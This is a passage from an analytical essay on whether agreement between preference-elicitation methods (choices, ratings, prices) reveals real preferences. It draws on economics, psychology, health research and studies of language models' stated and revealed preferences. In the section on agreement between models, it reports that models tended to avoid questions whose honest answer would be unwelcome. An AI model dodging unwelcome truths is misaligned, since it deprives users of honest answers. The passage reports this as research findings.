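The training result is less striking than it looks, because the researchers also changed the question. The control group said which path they preferred, while people trained on the first rule said which path had the highest score so far, and a correct answer to that expresses no preference. The experiment with displayed figures is cleaner because everyone answered the same question and nobody told participants to use the figures. Conformity still rose by 20 to 27 percentage points.

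Rewording alone had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward the first rule by about 10 points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no clear difference, perhaps because people already leaned toward the second rule.

After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the rule based on the best possible final score and 4.2 for the rule based on the score so far. Yet their choices fit the two rules equally often, about 75 percent of the time, so the choices alone could not show which rule people endorsed and which they merely followed.

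Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected only choices, so their results do not show that training makes different methods agree. But a labeler who has learned that warm replies are better can easily apply that rule when rating and ranking as well as when choosing, and people did carry the first rule over to a second game with different scores. A researcher could check whether training produced the agreement by comparing labelers who received different instructions, or none, and by asking labelers whether they agree with the instructions. Developers sometimes want labelers to apply a policy, and then agreement produced by training is a success, though it is still evidence about the policy rather than about what the labelers prefer.

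### Payments that ignore quantity

In all these cases, something in the study produced the agreement. A mistake is harder to detect when people had a stable response before anyone asked, but not the one the researcher wanted to measure. The best-known example comes from contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay for goods that no market sells, such as a clean lake or the survival of an obscure species.

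In 1994 Kahneman and Ritov, in *Determinants of stated willingness to pay for public goods*, presented environmental threats, health problems and other public issues as headlines. A typical headline announced that pollution threatened the peregrine falcon, and one more sentence proposed a program to protect it. There were 37 causes and 1,441 respondents. Each respondent used only one of four scales: a voluntary payment, support for the program, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. Memory therefore cannot explain any agreement between the scales. Kahneman and colleagues later printed the rank correlations between the average answers, with reliabilities in parentheses:

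| | Payment | Support | Importance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | (0.87) | | | |
| Support | 0.84 | (0.85) | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | (0.88) | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | (0.90) |

Correcting for unreliability raises the correlations between payments and the three ratings to about 0.98, 0.87 and 0.95. The causes rank in almost the same order by payment as by rating. An economist might take this as good evidence that the payments measure how much people value each program.

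But the amounts people say they would pay barely depend on how much good a program would do. In a 1992 study, different groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drown each year in uncovered oil ponds, and said what they would pay for nets to prevent it. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Residents of four western states would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one. In Britain, people would pay only 29 percent more for a road safety program that prevented three times as many injuries.

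Kahneman and colleagues explain both findings by saying that the sums people name express attitudes. An attitude, in their sense, is a feeling of some strength for or against something. Someone who reads about the oil ponds probably imagines one exhausted bird with soaked feathers. That image produces a feeling, which the person expresses in whatever units the survey provides, whether dollars or points on a scale. The payments and ratings agree because they come from the same feeling, and the number of birds hardly matters because it is not part of the image.

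An economic preference, by contrast, ranks whole outcomes, including their amounts. Apart from the effect of having less money left, what someone would pay for two programs together should equal what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they have the first. In one study, people would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone, but they allocated only 29 cents to it when they first named a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it up.

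Attitudes also depend on what else a person has in mind. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 people about damage to coral reefs and about multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. Each person judged one problem alone and then the other with both in view. These are the average ratings on scales from 0 to 6:

| | Satisfaction from contributing | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, judged first | 3.54 | 3.78 |
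| Myeloma, judged first | 2.84 | 3.24 |
| Coral reefs, judged second | 3.24 | 3.62 |
| Myeloma, judged second | 4.18 | 4.26 |

Both scales put coral reefs ahead among the problems judged first, but myeloma ahead among those judged second. Because the scales agreed on opposite orders, their agreement cannot show which problem people care about more. Payments, which came from other people, favored myeloma both times, though by more after a comparison. Adding a payment question would have shown that the scales' agreement was unreliable here, but including a method that compares the options directly would generally be safer. Across seven pairs of one health problem and one environmental problem, only 41 percent of people who named different sums for the two would pay more for the health problem, but 66 percent of choices favored it.

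### The economists' reply

Supporters of contingent valuation deny that the sums merely express attitudes. According to Kahneman and colleagues, some blame the flat responses on poor surveys and point to better ones in which quantity affects the answers. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell describe a study of drinking water in which a 600-fold increase in risk raised payments from $3.78 to $15.23. Other economists explain the flat responses by ordinary features of demand, since someone who has paid to clean one lake has less money left for the next and may not need a second lake as much. Michael Hanemann argues that framing a survey question as a referendum gives people a realistic task, and that the answers often predict real votes fairly well.

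Kahneman and colleagues respond that a fourfold rise is still far less than economic theory predicts, that the sums are too small to strain anyone's budget, and that reminding people of substitutes hardly changes their answers. They accept that a survey may predict a vote, but only a vote with the same wording and context. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, economists who reject contingent valuation, doubt that hypothetical payments measure preferences, but they keep the economic model for decisions with real consequences. The evidence from Kahneman and colleagues cannot refute that model for real decisions, since all of it comes from hypothetical questions.

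The two sides disagree about what people would pay for different quantities, and the correlations among the four scales cannot settle that. If better surveys showed payments rising as theory requires, the economists would have a good case, but because of those surveys rather than the agreement between payments and ratings. Flat payments also don't show that people had no preference at all. People may well have cared about drowning birds before the survey, but the survey did not find a preference about how many to save.

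### Telling a preference from an attitude

The corrected correlation of 0.98 between payment and support shows excellent convergent validity if the four scales are methods of measuring one attitude. But if economic value and political support are supposed to be different traits, the correlation is a failure of discriminant validity, because the payments add almost no information to a support rating.

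However, two measures can correlate highly without being the same. In another study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 899 adults judged 28 cases of firms whose products had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the firm's behavior was, some rated how severely to punish it, and some set damages in dollars. The three rankings of the cases correlated between 0.80 and 0.92. But in follow-up experiments, making the injury worse increased punishment ratings and damages without affecting outrage ratings, and making the firm larger increased only the damages.

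A researcher can test for a preference in the same way, by changing something that should matter to it, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the answers change. The oil-pond study varied the number of birds. An unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Ritov varied both the species and how far its population had declined. Larger declines raised importance ratings and contributions, but by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people were valuing the animals lost, a large decline should matter more for a species they love. Ratings and contributions agreed with each other even in this departure from the economic model.

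Suppose a user prefers chatbot replies that list their sources, whether asked to choose between replies, rate them, rank them or put a price on them. The user may want reliable information or may just like replies that look scholarly. A researcher could replace the sources with irrelevant ones that look equally respectable. If the user still favors the reply under all four methods, the agreement reflects the reply's appearance, and it isn't evidence that a reward model that scores the reply low has missed a preference for reliability. The user may still want reliable answers but lack the time to check the sources. To test for that, the researcher could tell the user which sources are irrelevant and ask again.

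### Language models as respondents

Some researchers now test whether language models have preferences of their own by comparing what a model says it prefers with what it chooses. Asking each question in a fresh conversation easily rules out memory of earlier answers as the reason they agree, but it is almost impossible to rule out a common source for the statements and the choices. The training that leads a model to describe itself as curious about philosophy may also lead it to pick philosophical topics.

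Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted methods from animal welfare research. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding. Then they put each model in a virtual building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the room with the stated topics cost 20 coins and the room with criticism cost 2. In others, the room with the stated topics paid 2 coins and the room with criticism paid 20.

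| Model | Share of letters on stated topics, no coins | Letters read when rooms cost coins (stated topics / criticism) | Letters read when rooms paid coins (stated topics / criticism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Random reading would give 25 percent in the first column. The choices of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 therefore matched their stated preferences, and Opus 4's did so even when the preferred option cost more or paid less. The coins are hard to interpret because nobody told the models what the coins were for, and the models could collect them without reading anything.

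Tagliabue and Dung rely on a version of the argument from agreement. They acknowledge that it requires models to detect their own preferences and report them accurately, and that the models' choices must not simply reflect a tendency to please people or safeguards that the developers built in. Their design also doesn't fully establish discriminant validity. The letters on stated topics competed only with chores and criticism, so a model might have favored any pleasant, open-ended subject. A stricter test would add a room of equally inviting letters on topics the model had not named.

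Their second experiment shows that consistent answers can be misleading. They gave the three Claude models and an open model a 42-item questionnaire about well-being, with each item in a separate conversation. Small changes to the prompt produced large changes in the total score. Asking for the answer in a code block raised Opus 4's average from 178 to 204, although scores within each condition varied by only about 5 points. A short fictional dialogue before each item raised Sonnet 3.7's average from 210 to 253. Within almost every condition, the answers still passed a test of internal consistency, even though the level of well-being they indicated changed with the prompt. Passing that test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because answering "neither agree nor disagree" to every item would pass and give a score of 168, and Sonnet 4's unaltered average was 170.

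### Stated and revealed preferences in models

Other studies find much less agreement. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave language models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked how likely the illness was. From both answers, they inferred how bad the model treated a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral as being. For example, if deferral is not an option and missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 1 in 11. A model that diagnoses only above 1 in 4 acts as if a missed illness were only three times as bad.

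When Yamin and colleagues asked the models directly for these costs, the answers matched between 24 and 60 percent of the models' decisions, depending on the model and the prompt. The inferred costs matched between 61 and 82 percent, but they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. The stated costs still did badly. Random guessing among the three possible decisions would match about a third, and the costs stated by one version of GPT-5 matched fewer.

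Agreement also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, when asked directly and when choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the researchers let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions but forced a choice in the dilemmas, agreement rose. For one Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed these answers in the dilemmas as well, correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, because the models declined to choose in most cases.

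Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers when they calculated the rankings. This is sensible for the direct questions because it removes weak comparisons, but the 0.7 still depends on forced choices in dilemmas where a model might otherwise have expressed no preference. The low correlations are not strong evidence either, because they come from the few choices that remained. Offering a "no preference" option is an easy check with people too, as long as the researcher reports how often they use it.

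### Agreement between models

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies choose between two tasks on the first line of a response and then begin the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version more often when tasks were tedious, such as sorting words, than when they were creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that, with other features equal, a typical model would pass over such a question about 86 percent of the time. The models ranked kinds of questions similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models, but the correlations were lower, around 0.5 to 0.6, for occupational tasks such as work in finance or real estate.

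This does not count as 20 independent confirmations, since the models may have learned from similar text and training methods. Wang and colleagues could not tell which stage of training produced the preferences, because they had no access to versions of the models from before the final stage. They also asked the models only for choices and did not compare these with a separate stated preference.

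The researchers came closest to using a second method when they let the models write freely and then built questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every kind of real question from Quora. This apparent agreement between free writing and choice may come partly from the quality of the writing, because a language model composed the new questions, people wrote the real ones, and the models also preferred well-written questions. Rewriting the real questions to the same standard would test this.

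### What agreement would show about a model

If a model's statements and choices agreed across many prompts, with neutral answers allowed and reasonable alternatives on offer, that would be good evidence of a stable disposition and would help predict what the model will do in new situations. The disposition would be real even if it came from training. Upbringing also shapes both what people say and what they choose, and we don't conclude from this that people have no preferences.

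A model's statements and choices may agree because training produced one tendency behind both, or because it produced two separate habits that happen to match. Agreement is consistent with both explanations, but an experiment might distinguish them. Researchers could train a copy of the model to choose different rooms, without training it on anything about its interests, and then ask what it likes to talk about. If its stated topics changed too, a single tendency would be the better explanation.

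The closest existing evidence comes from prompting. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction before the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the Claude models' choices fit theirs less well. A prompt is a weaker intervention than training, so this result does not rule out a common tendency.

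Even if a single tendency explained the results of both methods, we still wouldn't know whether satisfying it is good for the model. Tagliabue and Dung treat their results as evidence about welfare only on the assumption that a model can have welfare, and Wang and colleagues use "preference" to describe behavior without taking a position on whether models have experiences.

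## When methods disagree although a preference exists

The argument from agreement rests on the premise that if a person already prefers one option, different elicitation methods will mostly rank that option first. If this is often false, critics who wait for agreement will overlook many real misses. Methods could disagree about a real preference because the answers are noisy, the preference is weak, the methods measure different things, or one of them has a known bias. Much of the evidence comes from research on people's willingness to take risks, where psychologists and economists have compared hundreds of measures and found little agreement.

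### Noise and weak preferences

Many answers contain a lot of noise. *How serious is the measurement error problem in risk aversion tasks* analyzes 16 datasets in which people repeated one of four tasks within a session. In every task, measurement error made up about half of the variation. Two tasks this noisy would have a correlation of at most about 0.5, even if they measured exactly the same thing.

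Asking again reduces noise, but weak preferences need many more repeated answers than strong ones. Suppose a user likes one reply better than another by 2 points out of ten, and each answer differs from the true gap by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single answer favors the right reply 98 percent of the time, and four methods that each ask once all favor it 91 percent of the time. If the true gap is only 0.2 points, a single answer is right 58 percent of the time. The four methods agree on about 14 percent of such pairs, barely more than the 12.5 percent expected from coin flips, and more than a fifth of those agreements are on the wrong reply. To be right 98 percent of the time, each method would need to average a hundred answers.

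A small bias can also reverse a weak preference. If one method favors longer replies by half a point, and the user prefers the shorter reply by less than that, the method will usually rank the longer one first. Collecting a hundred answers with that method would then make the wrong ranking look certain.

Failing to detect such a weak preference does little harm, since the user loses almost nothing by getting the other reply. Missing a strong preference because of noise does more harm, but asking more questions can fix that.

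### Different questions

Willingness to pay depends on how much money someone has. A rich user who mildly likes a reply may offer more for it than a poor user who loves it, which weakens the agreement between willingness to pay and ratings across people. Income matters less when comparing one person's offers, because the same budget limits them all. Someone who would choose a cabin over a flat if both were free should normally offer more for the cabin.

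The order can change only if spending the money changes which place she wants. Suppose the woman planning a weekend away prefers the cabin as long as she can afford to hire a car to reach it. If both places are free, she can afford the car and chooses the cabin. If she spends more than 200 dollars on a place to stay, she cannot afford the car and prefers the flat, which is near a train station. She could therefore offer 200 dollars for the cabin and 260 for the flat without being inconsistent. An economist would say that she has one preference, which covers both the place and the money she has left.

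The researcher could check this explanation by asking her to choose between the two places at 230 dollars each. If she picks the flat, the methods disagreed because she was answering a different question in each. But if a user's prices and choices conflict for chatbot replies worth a dollar or two to them, the cause is probably something else, because paying so little should not change which reply anyone wants.

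### Overpricing the long shot

The cause of reversals between choices and prices in gambling is better understood. The student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed chose an almost certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600, but priced the safer bet at 400 and the long shot at 500 or more. Offering him 450 points for certain would help locate the problem. If he would take the 450 points over the long shot, he has overpriced the long shot. If he would take the safer bet over the 450 points, he has underpriced the safer bet. Otherwise, he prefers the long shot to the 450 points and the 450 points to the safer bet. Those preferences fit his prices, but they form a circle with his earlier choice of the safer bet over the long shot.

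Circular choices would be evidence against a preference, because no ranking of the three options fits them. But Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that circularity cannot adequately explain the reversals. They attributed most reversals to a failure of procedure invariance, especially the overpricing of bets that offer a small chance of a large prize. They explained this overpricing by scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes and prices are both sums of money, so the prize has more influence when people name a price than when they choose. They also used scale compatibility to explain a new kind of reversal in preferences about time.

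A simple model illustrates the effect. Suppose that a person values a bet at

$$v = p \times x^k$$

where $p$ is the probability of winning, $x$ is the prize and $k$ is how heavily the prize counts. Suppose also that $k$ is 0.7 when the person chooses and 0.9 when they name a price. For two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, leaving out the small losses, the values are:

| Bet | Value when choosing | Value when pricing |
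|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of $4 | 2.61 | 3.45 |
| 33% chance of $16 | 2.30 | 4.00 |

The person chooses the safer bet and puts a higher price on the long shot, as many of the students did.

The student's answers don't establish that his preference is intact and that pricing merely distorts it. The model would fit equally well if 0.9 were his true $k$ and choosing made him neglect the prize. If a kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high, the flour still has a definite weight, and a cook can find the error by weighing something whose weight is already known, then subtract it. The same check isn't possible here because no bet has a known value to the student apart from his answers.

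A researcher correcting for the bias should also avoid estimating it from the pairs she wants to correct, since this could make the methods agree by construction. She could estimate it from one set of bets, use it to correct a person's prices for another set, and test whether the corrected prices predict the same person's choices in that second set. If they do, both kinds of answer probably reflect a common attitude to the bets, but this is not evidence that choices express that attitude without distortion.

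In this model, many preferences are the same whichever method is right. Suppose the safer bet stays the same while the long shot's prize changes. A person with a $k$ of 0.7 prefers the long shot once its prize exceeds about $19.20, and a person with a $k$ of 0.9 prefers it above about $13.60. So choices and prices both favor the safer bet if the prize is $10, and both favor the long shot if it is $25. The methods disagree only when the prize is between the two thresholds. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately looked for pairs that would produce reversals, so we can't tell from their results how often methods disagree about ordinary pairs.

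### Thirty-nine measures of risk preference

Risk preference, a person's general appetite for risk, is a harder test of the premise because researchers measure it in many ways. In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) ask whether it is stable over time like intelligence, whether different measures capture the same thing, and whether it predicts behavior. A real preference might be stable and predict behavior even if different measures of it don't capture the same thing.

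That is close to what the evidence suggests. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, each of whom spent a whole day in the study. Twenty-two measures were self-reported attitudes, such as whether people see themselves as willing to take risks. Nine came from behavioral tasks, most of them with real money at stake, in which participants chose between lotteries, for example, or decided how far to pump up a simulated balloon. The other eight asked how often people smoke, gamble or do other risky things. The average correlations, after controlling for age, sex and study center, were:

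| | Attitudes | Tasks | Frequency of risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.20 | | |
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The tasks hardly agreed with the self-reports and agreed only slightly more with one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked the participants on each task and averaged the ranks, the averages were close to what random ranking would have produced.

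Yet Frey and colleagues found a general factor, which they call R, that explained substantial variation in many of the questions about attitudes and activities but little or none in the tasks. Their model also included seven factors for narrower areas such as health and investment. Together the eight factors explained 31 percent of the variation in the measures, and R accounted for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures. Their scores on R correlated 0.85 between the two occasions, compared with an average of 0.68 for individual attitude measures and 0.46 for tasks.

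Campbell and Fiske would have been suspicious of R, since all the measures behind it are self-reports. Someone who likes to describe himself as daring may do so on every questionnaire, and again six months later. Frey and colleagues argue that self-reports contain more than bias. They cite a review of impulsivity research in which descriptions by people who knew the person correlated about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with behavioral tasks.

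Government records are a more direct check because they don't depend on how people describe themselves. *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde et al., 2023) compared four self-report questions and four paid tasks with the behavior of 4,282 Dutch workers. Statistics Netherlands supplied data on the workers' savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and the workers reported how well they followed COVID-19 advice on handwashing and social distancing. Each self-report measure was significantly related to at least six of the seven kinds of behavior, while no task was related to more than three. People whose stated willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, an increase of 37 percent over the average. Bokern and colleagues found little evidence that the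 tasks did worse because they were more complicated.

People therefore seem to have a stable tendency to take or avoid risks that shows up in self-reports but mostly not in tasks. A researcher who required the two to agree would have missed it. The premise that a real preference makes methods agree does not hold in general for these methods.

These studies compare people, though, and correlations across people can be low even when everyone shares a preference and every method detects it. So the low correlations do not imply that methods usually disagree about particular options. The studies are better evidence that a low correlation does not mean there is nothing to measure.

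### How much of the disagreement is noise

The tasks in these studies are noisy, which could explain why they agree so little with other measures. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of data on this question, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. Reliability averaged 0.61 for self-reported attitudes, 0.60 for self-reported frequency of risky activities and 0.25 for behavioral tasks. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds.

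For an attitude question and a task with these reliabilities, the highest correlation that one could expect is

$$\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.25} \approx 0.39$$

A correlation of 0.39 would therefore be consistent with perfect agreement between the underlying traits, but Frey and colleagues found only 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.39 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.15, so the traits behind the two measures would share only about 2 percent of their variation. The tasks were more reliable in Frey and colleagues' own sample, so noise explains even less of the gap. The retest correlations there, 0.68 and 0.46, imply a maximum correlation of about 0.56 and a corrected correlation of about 0.11.

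If scores follow a bell curve, two measures that correlate at 0.39 agree about which of two randomly chosen people takes more risks 63 percent of the time. Two measures that correlate at 0.06 agree 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The same calculation gives a different result for measures of the same kind. The table uses Bagaïni and colleagues' averages, so the corrected values are rough.

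| Measures compared | Average correlation | Maximum given the noise | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attitude questions | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| An attitude question and a task | 0.1 or less | 0.39 | 0.26 or less |

On these figures, noise could account for most of the disagreement between tasks. Frey and colleagues' data suggest otherwise, since their tasks correlated at 0.08, far below what a retest correlation of 0.46 would allow. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. The tasks in Bagaïni and colleagues' data mostly concern finance, such as investment, gambling and insurance, while Frey and colleagues also included a card game and a test of behavior in traffic.

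Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, are the most optimistic about correcting for noise. They argue that researchers who ignore measurement error may mistake its effects for new phenomena, and that correcting for it substantially changes several well-known results. Their technique requires each person to answer by the same method at least twice. The random errors in the two attempts should be unrelated, so a researcher can use each attempt to isolate the part of the other that recurs, then compare those parts across methods. Bokern and colleagues report that Gillen and colleagues measured risk preference in 819 students by four methods, and that the technique raised the correlations between methods from 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71.

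Bokern and colleagues applied the same technique to their Dutch sample, with these results:

| Measures compared | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Two self-reports | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| A self-report and a task | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

Gillen and colleagues are right that noise hides a good deal of agreement, but most of the hidden agreement is between similar methods. Even the most closely related self-report and task correlate at only 0.39 after correction, so each leaves about 85 percent of the variation in the other unexplained. Frey and colleagues also corrected their correlations for noise, and the gap between tasks and self-reports remained. They warn that the correction greatly inflates some values when reliability is low, and cite advice to use it only for measures with reliabilities of at least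 0.7, which few of the tasks reach.

Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They examined why some of 65,432 correlations between measures were higher than others. Whether the two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2 percent of the differences, and whether they were of the same kind explained 7.5 percent. Reliability explained less than 1 percent.

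### Why tasks and self-reports differ

If noise is not the main cause, self-reports and tasks may measure different things. Someone who says she is willing to take risks is describing her life in general, while in a lottery task she decides what to do with a few euros and a stated probability. Answers about how often people take risks also depend on opportunity. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that people who own cars have more chances to drive dangerously, and that heavy drinking may reflect addiction as well as a taste for risk. Two people who are equally willing to take risks could give very different answers.

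Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences during the tasks. Each task has its own layout, instructions and cues, which may lead people to think about different things and so give different answers. When people describe themselves, they may recall similar episodes from their lives each time, which would make their answers consistent. This explanation fits the low agreement between tasks. Under it, a person could still have a stable general attitude to risk while constructing a new preference during a task such as the simulated balloon.

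The same could be true of chatbot users. A user might consistently like direct advice, and show it in how he describes himself and which assistants he keeps using. But when he chooses between pairs of replies, he might go by whatever he happens to notice. His statements and choices would then disagree even though he has a preference. A researcher could find out which to trust by checking what each predicts outside the study, as Bokern and colleagues did with government records.

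### Similar priorities, different trade-offs

Health researchers have compared methods on a problem closer to ranking options, since patients often trade one feature of a treatment against another. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differ in attributes such as effectiveness and side effects, and the researcher infers how much each attribute matters. *Convergent Validity Between Discrete Choice Experiment And Other Stated Preference Methods* (2022) compares this method with others in four groups of patients. In best-worst scaling, people pick the best and worst items from a set. In swing weighting, they judge how much it would matter to improve each attribute from its worst level to its best. In the threshold technique, the researcher varies a risk until the person would no longer accept it.

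| Patients | Number | Other method | Range by discrete choice | Range by other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromuscular disease | 140 | Best-worst scaling | 4.1 to 43.4 | 8.9 to 24.7 |
| Diabetes | 495 | Swing weighting | 3.8 to 49.7 | 11.9 to 16.8 |
| Heart attack | 335 | Best-worst scaling | 2.0 to 85.5 | 0.2 to 69.0 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 982 | Threshold technique | −3.5 to 49.2 | 1.1 to 18.1 |

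The figures for the first two groups are the relative weights of the attributes. Those for heart attack patients are probabilities of uptake, and those for arthritis patients are the highest risks they would accept. In every group, the two methods gave similar rankings of the most important attributes, and in three of the four the same attribute came first. But discrete choice produced a significantly wider range each time.

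Methods that disagree only about how strongly patients prefer each attribute may still disagree about which treatment patients prefer. Suppose that both methods put the same attribute first for the diabetes patients, and that the weights add up to 100. By discrete choice, that attribute has a weight of 49.7, and no two of the others can match it, because all the others together come to only 50.3. By swing weighting, it has a weight of 16.8, and any two of the others outweigh it, since each has a weight of at least 11.9. Suppose also that one treatment has the best level of the top attribute and the worst level of two others, and a second treatment has the worst level of the top attribute and the best level of those two. If the treatments are otherwise the same, discrete choice implies that patients prefer the first, and swing weighting implies that they prefer the second.

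Even if two methods both show that users value accuracy above warmth and warmth above brevity, they might disagree about which of two replies users prefer. A researcher has to ask users about those replies or check that the weights each method gives these qualities rank the replies in the same order.

*Convergent Validity Between Discrete Choice Experiment And Other Stated Preference Methods* attributes the wider ranges to the mechanics and biases of the methods, and notes that none of them is a gold standard because patients' true preferences are unknown. A plausible guess is that people who choose between whole treatments simplify the task by looking at one or two attributes, while people who judge each attribute in turn feel they should give every one some weight. If so, the two methods distort the weights in opposite directions, and the true trade-off may lie between their results.

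*Study Finds Best-Worst Scaling Comparable to Discrete Choice Experiment* (2016), an announcement from the health economics society ISPOR, reports that in research on hip replacements, the two methods gave comparable weights but different estimates of the highest risk patients would accept.

Two methods can also agree on the highest risk people will accept on average but disagree about individuals. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed, in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, asked 249 people about devices for treating blocked arteries in the legs. Some devices made a repeat procedure less likely but raised the risk of dying within five years above a baseline of 8 percent. The average increase in risk that people would accept was similar by discrete choice and by the threshold technique, but for 48.2 percent of individuals the two estimates differed by more than 2 percentage points. Such a difference affects a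 decision only when the risk a device adds falls between the two estimates. Someone who would accept an extra 10 points by one method and 14 by the other would, by both methods, take a device that added 5 points and refuse one that added 20.

### What disagreement licenses

When methods disagree about two options, a researcher should usually withhold judgment for now, because the cause could be noise, a weak preference, or an unidentified bias in one method. She can rule out noise by repeating each method. A method as unreliable as the risk tasks would often give answers too noisy to count as evidence either way, like the panicking user's prices for the two replies, and requiring it to agree with the others could lead her to reject claims that the others support well. She should therefore test each method's reliability before deciding which ones to include, so that she cannot drop a method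 because she dislikes its answer.

Suppose instead that the user picks the warm reply all six times he is asked to choose, but offers clearly more money for the blunt one all six times he is asked to price them. Noise cannot plausibly explain this. He may have chosen based on what he wanted to read that night and priced the replies based on how much they would help him the next day. He would then have two compatible preferences, and critics could say that the reward model missed one of them if the developers meant it to track that one.

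If both questions were clearly about the same thing, the best description may be that he has no single preference. He favors the warm reply when he chooses and the blunt one when he names a price, and neither answer has priority. Critics would need an independent reason to discount one of the methods before they could claim that the reward model missed his preference. One such reason could be evidence that a bias that also appears on other pairs distorts pricing but not choice. Another could be evidence that his choices predict which replies he later uses and his prices do not.

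Concluding that he has no preference at all requires stronger evidence. Repeated cycles in his choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would support that conclusion because no ranking fits them. Even splits within each method are less decisive, since someone with a preference of 0.2 points would be expected to favor the better reply only 58 times in 100.

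## How far feedback formats agree in reward-learning data

Most of the evidence so far comes from bets, health states and attitudes to risk, not from the judgments that reward models learn from. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early comparison of ratings and choices for chatbot responses, found that the two formats disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs. However, most of these disagreements were ties in one format but not the other, rather than opposite preferences, and the ratings and choices came from different people.

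### Ratings and choices of the same responses

Bansal and colleagues collected responses to a wide range of instructions from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. Some workers rated each response alone from 1 to 7. Others saw two responses to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers turned the ratings into an order, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie, and combined three people's answers in each format. They also put both questions to a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their results regroup as follows:

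| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One format ties, the other has a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Both put the same response first | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| They put different responses first | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Agreement when neither format ties | 66% | 62% |

In about three quarters of the human disagreements, one format gives a tie and the other a winner. A seven-point scale makes ties likely, especially since about 80 percent of the responses scored above 4. Rounding may have added more ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among raters, they rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would count as a tie. Many of GPT-3.5's ties arose because the researchers asked it about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its pick changed.

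Some of the matches are luck. People's ratings produced ties on 40.8 percent of pairs and their choices on 30.9 percent. Two formats that gave answers at random in the same proportions as these people would match 33 percent of the time. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the formats achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.406 - 0.331}{1 - 0.331} \approx 0.11$$

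Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so 0.11 is very low. On the roughly 208 pairs where neither format produced a tie, kappa rises to about 0.32. Noise alone could produce that value, because two formats that each matched a real preference 78 percent of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 66 percent of pairs.

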